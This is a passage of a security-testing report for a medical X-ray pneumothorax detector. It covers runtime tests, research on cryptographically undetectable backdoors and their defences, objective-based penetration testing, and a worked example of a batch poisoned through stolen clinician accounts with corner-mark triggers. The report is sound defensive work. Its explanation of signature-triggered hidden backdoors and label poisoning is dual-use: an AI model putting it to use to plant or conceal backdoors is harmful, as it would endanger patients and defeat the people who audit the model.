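A manufacturer that has tested every upstream stage still has to test the running product, because an intruder on a hospital server could replace a sound model with a bad one. Runtime tests can also expose some upstream faults. The test plan should list these faults, so that nobody mistakes a clean penetration test for evidence about the training labels.

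### What the runtime methods establish

A vulnerability scanner lists the software and network services on a machine and compares their versions with databases of known flaws. In a bulletin on its guide to security testing, NIST (2008) groups scanning with techniques that identify possible weaknesses, and penetration testing with techniques that confirm them. A scan might show that the pneumothorax detector's package contains a vulnerable image library. If the training server uses the same library, it has the same flaw. The scan would not find a backdoored weight file, because no database lists it.

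Fuzz testing starts with a valid X-ray file and changes it at random, for instance by cutting it short or altering a length field, to see whether the product crashes. If three million such files cause no crash, the crash rate for files made the same way is probably below one in a million. An attacker who has studied the code may still design a file that crashes the product.

Ordinary fuzzing looks for crashes, so it misses backdoors that make the model return a wrong score. Engineers can add a second failure rule, for example that the test fails if a small mark in the corner of an X-ray changes the score by more than 0.05. This automates the earlier method of adding marks to images to search for backdoors, but it still depends on guessing the trigger.

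Penetration testing is the conventional method most likely to reach an upstream stage. The detector sends radiologists' corrections back for retraining, so a tester with one hospital's account could try to submit corrections for another hospital. If the server accepts them, the tester has found a way to poison the next model through the running product. A tester authorized to test only as far as the hospital server could not try this.

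Adversarial-input testing changes valid inputs in ways meant to fool the model. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) describes two ways to do this with images, using either changes too faint to see or small printed patches. It also lists two tools that cover more than language models. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox handles several types of data but takes expertise to configure, and Counterfit adapts poorly to complex attacks.

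Patches can also fool untampered models, so a patch that fools the detector does not prove tampering. Testers can try the same patch on an older version trained on trusted data. If the patch fools only the new version, engineers should search the new training images for similar patterns.

A language model, such as the one that drafts X-ray reports, can answer the same prompt differently each time, so Lempinen and colleagues recommend repeating each test under the same conditions. If an attack works 10% of the time, testers need 22 runs to have about a 90% chance of seeing it work. Their 25 scripted conversations exposed weaknesses in all nine language models they tried. The model used to grade the answers was right 92% of the time, so people would still need to check its grades.

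| Method | What a clean result supports | Upstream fault it can expose | Upstream fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanning | The scanned machines have no flaw that the scanner recognises | A vulnerable library in the package | Poisoned labels, a replaced model file |
| Fuzz testing | Malformed files like those sent do not crash the product | A bug in a file reader that the training server also uses | A backdoor that a valid X-ray activates |
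| Penetration testing | Testers with the stated access and time did not break in | A route from a hospital account to the retraining data | A false label from an authorised reader |
| Adversarial-input testing | The attacks tried do not change too many results | A backdoor whose trigger resembles a tested patch | A backdoor with an unfamiliar trigger |

### When queries cannot find a backdoor

More runtime testing will not necessarily find a backdoor's trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a malicious trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that no feasible number of queries will reveal.

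Their method uses a digital signature. Suppose an outside company trains the detector and keeps a secret key. In simplified form, the backdoored model treats the last digits of some pixel values as a signature on the rest of the image. If the signature is valid, the model gives the score the company wants. Otherwise, it gives its normal score. The model can check a signature with only the public key, but making one requires the secret key. The company can therefore control the result for any X-ray with changes too small to see.

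A tester who found even one X-ray on which the backdoored and original models disagreed would have forged a signature. If one pattern of digits in 2¹²⁸ were valid for an image, a tester trying a billion patterns a second for a year would have about a 1 in 10²² chance of finding it. Seeing other triggered X-rays would not help the tester make a new one.

The theorem assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the tester has realistic computing power and sees only the model's answers. It also assumes that the attacker controls the finished model, so a labelling contractor could not use this method. The theorem does not show that every backdoor is hard to find, and a search may find a crude corner mark. The detector also resizes X-rays before scoring them, which would probably destroy a signature in the last digits unless the attacker had planned for it.

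Inspecting the weights might reveal the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that remain hidden from someone who has all the weights and training data. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this result covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and pretrained models do not fit that description.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to deeper networks. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell their backdoored models from honest ones. Their proof requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs. Pixel values are whole numbers, but engineers normally train the first layer of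 an X-ray model, so the proof would not cover the detector. The backdoor also has a different effect, giving two very different images almost the same output. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) claims an extension to modern image networks that keeps accuracy on clean blood-cell images at 98%.

### Replies to the theorem

Kaneko argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) that an attacker who works only through false labels cannot get this kind of protection. Training on the poisoned data teaches the model a rule for recognising triggers. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could repeat the training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's own model cannot learn it either.

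Kaneko tested this on four language models, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on one of these numbers, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on all 16, both sides did no better than guessing.

The defender still needs examples of the trigger. Kaneko tried to get them from the backdoored model with an existing search method. This worked when the trigger combined up to eight pieces of text, though often with more examples, and mostly failed at ten. The proof also excludes poisoned inputs that an attacker optimises around a secret, so it may not cover every clean-label attack. For the detector, the result is most useful after someone finds a few marked X-rays, because engineers can then learn the pattern and search the rest of the collection for it.

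Another approach is to check each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which an attacker changes a model's answer on a randomly chosen input and on few others. The defender sees the model and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. If computers can efficiently learn the type of model from examples, the defender can win efficiently. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can scramble general programs of reasonable size so that no efficient defence works. These results do not provide a ready-made monitor for a large X-ray network.

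Sometimes a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and has it add the two answers. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which avoids relying on any one input that an attacker may have corrupted. The paper's proofs cover tasks whose correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns, and nobody has shown that diagnosing a pneumothorax from an image is such a task.

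If an outside company trains a model, the manufacturer therefore needs evidence about the training as well as the finished model file. The 2022 paper suggests having the company prove that it ran the agreed program with random numbers it did not choose. This would take considerably more computation than the training, and it is much harder to apply when the company also designs the training method.

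### Testing for violated objectives

A conventional penetration test succeeds when the tester gains control of something, such as an account or a server. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, July 2026) proposes that a test should also succeed when an attacker makes the system fail at its purpose, which the paper calls an operational objective. The tester must show a feasible route for the attacker, so an ordinary wrong answer does not count.

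Their workflow has six steps, applied here to the detector:

1. **Define the objective.** "The detector should be safe" is too vague to test. A better objective is that nobody can make it drop a flag from a pneumothorax it would otherwise find.
2. **List the behaviour that affects it.** This includes the score, the flag and the study's place in the radiologist's queue.
3. **List the attacker's routes.** Someone might alter an X-ray, a returned correction, a training label or a setting.
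4. **Define failure.** The test fails if a mark removes more than five of the 360 flags that the detector gives on the 400 positive studies.
5. **Run the scenario.** Testers score the studies without the mark, then with it. Suppose the number of flags falls from 360 to 20.
6. **Report the evidence.** The report gives the attacker's access, the success rate, the harm to patients and the repair.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues would call this a confirmed penetration if an attacker could feasibly plant and use the mark, and a conditional one if the mark worked only on one hospital's processor. If the scores fell but no objective failed, they would call the detector susceptible but not penetrated. They have separate categories for model errors that no attacker could cause and for tests that found no penetration.

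Allahbakhsh and colleagues report no experiments, but their proposal is useful in practice for writing the test agreement. An agreement that lists only servers and network addresses might not allow a tester to change a label, even in a copy of the data. They want the agreement to specify which behaviours the tester may try to change and by what means.

### How far product testing should extend

One view is that product security tests should stop at the device boundary and leave development systems to quality audits and IT controls. The opposing view is that testers should attack every stage that can change clinical behaviour.

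One argument for testing at the device boundary is that it costs less. A manufacturer can test one signed package on a few supported machines, while the development systems may include several hospitals, a labelling contractor and a cloud provider. Upstream testers also need access to labels, models and sometimes patient data, so their accounts create a new risk. Product test results apply to an exact file, whereas permission test results can be outdated the next day. This approach also has some regulatory support, since FDA describes its February 2026 guidance as covering device design, labelling and premarket documents, and the quality rule already requires controls on suppliers.

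Supporters of wider testing can reply that testing only within the device boundary excludes the attacks that product tests are least able to find. An auditor may confirm that the contractor has a password policy without trying to change a label from the contractor's account. Trying this in a copy of the database takes an afternoon, so upstream testing need not be expensive, and it shows directly whether the control works. Allahbakhsh and colleagues include training data and model suppliers among the routes a test should consider, while keeping conventional tests in the programme.

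A company that sells pretrained weights may refuse to show its data or allow test attacks on its systems. Under the narrow view, the manufacturer would rely on the contract and tests of the finished product. Under the wider view, it would seek the right to audit or test the supplier, but a small customer may not get that right. In either case, the manufacturer should record the refusal as a gap and add its own checks, or choose another supplier.

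The two sides disagree less if the IT department already tests the development controls by attacking them. The product team can then use those results without repeating the work. If nobody runs these tests, the argument for a wider scope is stronger, because a successful change to the label table or registry can harm patients while the product passes every conventional test. A reasonable scope includes every system that can change the released model, its settings or the evidence for approving it, and any system that holds patient data. Other systems, such as payroll, can be left out unless an attacker could use them to reach one of these.

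### One programme for both kinds of test

The manufacturer should start with the threat model and write down which test covers each threat, who will run it and what result counts as a pass. The scope should name the exact model, software versions and accounts. It should also name the suppliers whose systems the testers may not touch.

The testers should not have built the control they are testing, and they should report to someone who is not responsible for the release date. They can be employees from another team. An outside firm is useful for the penetration test because its staff have no loyalty to the design, but it will need a data scientist and a radiologist to help judge changes in the detector's behaviour.

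As in the upstream tests, testers work in an isolated copy of the system, which must also have its own signing keys and no route to the update server. Fictional patients are enough for testing permissions, logs and data leaks. They are less suitable for measuring diagnostic accuracy, because generated X-rays may lack the features that cause a model to make errors on real ones. Accuracy tests need real, de-identified X-rays, protected in the same way as the training data.

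The agreement should include rules for stopping. Testers stop immediately if a planted record leaves the isolated copy, if they find unexpected patient data, or if their work slows a hospital system. They also need a rule for when to end the search, such as after three million malformed files and 48 hours without a new type of crash. No release goes out while any critical finding with high or medium exploitability remains open.

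The order of the tests can save work:

1. Check that the isolated copy is isolated and matches the real permissions.
2. Test who can change the data, registry, evaluation and release settings.
3. Screen the data before training on them.
4. Evaluate the trained model and test it for patient-data leakage.
5. Convert and package the model, then compare it with the approved version.
6. Scan and fuzz the package, then run the penetration and adversarial-input tests.
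7. Plant a harmless fault at an early stage and see which checks find it.

A slow penetration test of the hospital server can run alongside the earlier steps. The final tests must use the signed package that hospitals will receive.

Suppose a tester uses one hospital's account to submit false corrections for another. On the threat model's scale, this is highly exploitable and critical, because anyone with a stolen password could make the next model miss pneumothoraces. Engineers change the server so that it checks which hospital owns each study. The tester then repeats the original attack, tries bulk uploads, edited hospital codes and an expired account, and confirms that genuine corrections still work.

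After fixing an upstream flaw, the manufacturer must also search the logs for earlier misuse, because the fix does not undo the effect of false labels on models already trained. If the logs do not cover the whole time the flaw was open, the manufacturer should re-examine the corrections it received during that time.

### What should trigger a repeat

The table links each kind of change to the tests that it affects.

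| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New hospital or other data source | Source checks, blinded relabelling, patient overlap, privacy |
| New labelling contractor or changed permissions | Unauthorised changes, planted labelling faults |
| New base model | Source and file safety, backdoor tests, full evaluation, adversarial inputs |
| New library, compiler or processor | Scanning, fuzzing, comparison of installed and approved models |
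| Retraining, even with unchanged code | Data screening, evaluation, privacy, final form, adversarial inputs |
| New attack or advisory | The affected tests, updated to include the new attack |
| Security incident | Every test after the earliest point the attacker may have reached |

The manufacturer should trigger these tests automatically where it can. For example, the release program can block a package if the library list has changed since the last scan. The program cannot detect that a contractor has hired a subcontractor, so the contract should require the contractor to notify the manufacturer.

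### A smaller programme

A manufacturer with six employees cannot run every test in this report each quarter. It can start with the few controls that protect many stages, and do the following for every release:

- One person approves the training data and another approves the model, and the release program checks both approvals and the signature.
- An independent radiologist relabels 150 randomly chosen studies from the new batch. At a minute each, this takes two and a half hours.
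- An outside clinical partner holds the test labels and calculates the result.
- An automatic process scans the package, fuzzes the file reader and compares 50 X-rays with the approved model.

Once a year, an outside tester attacks the label table, registry, evaluation and running product. After a major change to the training method, the manufacturer pays for a privacy test and a backdoor audit. It can reduce the work further by buying fewer outside components and not accepting automatic corrections from hospitals.

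Wang and colleagues propose security tests for products that write text. The tests use free models and run on an ordinary computer with 16 GB of memory. They grade harmful answers on a five-point scale and count a score of four or five as a successful attack. Wang and colleagues have published no results from the tests, and the small models they chose may behave differently from the product, so the manufacturer should run the same prompts on its own model.

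This programme leaves larger gaps than the full one. A sample of 150 may miss a small attack, and a year may pass before anyone notices a faulty permission. The manufacturer should state these gaps in its risk file. Having few staff does not make a critical risk acceptable, so the manufacturer may need to delay a feature it cannot test.

### Coverage of the pneumothorax detector

| Stage | Threat | Upstream test | Runtime test | Evidence | Remaining gap |
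|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | A hospital sends altered X-rays | Trace records to the archive | Penetration test of the upload service | Hashes, transfer logs | Changes made before the first hash |
| Labelling | A contractor hides small pneumothoraces | Attempt label changes, relabel a sample | None that tests the labels directly | Blocked attempts, readers' results | Few or borderline false labels |
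| Training | Someone plants a backdoor | Backdoor audit, provenance check | Add marks to valid X-rays | Audit curves, signed record | An unknown trigger |
| Registry | Someone replaces the approved model | Change a byte, move the approval label | Compare the installed model's hash | Rejected promotions | A trusted signer who approves a bad file |
| Evaluation | Someone excludes missed cases | Submit bad models, recompute the result | None that tests the pass decision | Signed criteria, matching counts | Wrong reference labels in both copies |
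| Privacy | An attacker identifies training patients | Search logs, run membership tests | Query the installed detector | Error rates, exposed patients | A stronger future attack |
| Packaging and installation | A changed setting causes missed cases | Compare the final and approved models | Fuzzing, tampering tests, 50-case check | Hashes, scores, alerts | Rare differences on one hospital's hardware |
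| Retraining | A clinician's account returns false corrections | Screen every batch | Try to submit another hospital's data | Contributor counts, relabelling results | Patient attackers who use several accounts |

A product could still show the effect of an attack even if the entry under runtime testing is "none". For example, a badly poisoned detector may miss so many pneumothoraces that radiologists notice. But waiting for them to notice is not a test, and some patients would already have been harmed by then.

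### Following a poisoned batch

Suppose hospitals return 10,000 studies for the next quarterly update. An intruder at one hospital has access to the imaging archive and four clinicians' stolen passwords. The intruder adds a small corner mark to 200 X-rays that show a pneumothorax and uses the four accounts to label them negative. Each account supplies 50 studies, which is the manufacturer's limit.

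The contributor check passes. The source check also passes, because the hospital hashed the images after the intruder had changed them. The permission tests correctly passed that month too, since the four accounts are allowed to submit corrections.

An independent radiologist then relabels 300 studies chosen at random from the batch. The sample should contain about six of the 200 poisoned studies and, at the usual error rate of 2%, about six honest mistakes. The radiologist finds 12 wrong labels, a total that honest mistakes alone would reach only about 2% of the time. Six of the 12 carry the same corner mark and came from the four accounts.

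Sampling the batch separately made this possible. A random sample of 150 from the 10,000 new studies has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 200, while a sample from all 210,000 training images would have to include about 3,000 for the same chance.

The manufacturer stops the update and keeps the logs. The hospital changes the passwords and looks for altered X-rays in its archive. Engineers use the marked images as examples of the trigger and search every earlier batch for similar ones. They then remove the affected studies and retrain from weights saved before the first affected study arrived. Before release, they add the mark to the 400 positive test studies, and the new model should still flag about 360.

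If the radiologist had missed the pattern, the search with artificial corner marks might still have exposed the backdoor, but the model would probably have passed every other later check.

### Why two checks may not multiply

Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the second misses 10% of the attacks that got past the first, so together they miss:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

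The share of attacks that both checks miss is the share that the first check misses multiplied by the share of those that the second also misses. If the first check misses 10% of attacks and the second misses all of the same ones, the combined miss rate is 10%. If the second misses half of them, the combined rate is 5%. The combined rate can also fall below 1% if each check is good at finding what the other misses.

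Blinded relabelling and the comparison of labellers' totals both look for wrong labels, so both miss attacks that use correct labels and a hidden pattern. Suppose 80 of 1,000 attacks are of this kind, and each check also misses 20 of the other 920. Each check then misses 10% of the attacks. Even if the misses among the 920 are independent, the two checks together miss about 8%, rather than the 1% expected if all their misses were independent.

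Testers can measure how often both checks miss the same fault by running them on the same planted faults. If each check misses 20 of 200 faults and the misses are independent, about two faults should escape both. If 12 escape both, the combined miss rate is 6%, and the manufacturer needs a different kind of check.

### Questions for a reviewer

A long list of threats can look thorough even if nobody has tested the controls. A reviewer can ask the manufacturer:

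- **Who can change a training label today, and when did someone last try to misuse each type of account?** The answer should include the test date, the number of attempts and the stored data afterwards.
- **Can you follow one threat from the threat model to a raw test result?** A policy or a statement that the risk is low does not show that a control works.
- **Which exact files did the testers examine?** Their hashes should match the package in hospitals, or the manufacturer should explain every difference.
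- **What did your checks miss when someone planted faults?** A report of no misses deserves a closer look at how many faults the tester planted and whether the screening team knew about them.
- **Which attacks would get past all the controls for this threat?** If the manufacturer multiplies miss rates, ask for the results on the same faults.
- **What did a supplier refuse to show you, and what did you do about it?**
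- **Which tests did you repeat after the last retraining, and which did you skip?** The manufacturer should be able to give a reason for each omission.
- **Who can stop a release, and what happened the last time a security test failed?** Ask to see the finding, the repair, the retest and the decision about models already in hospitals.
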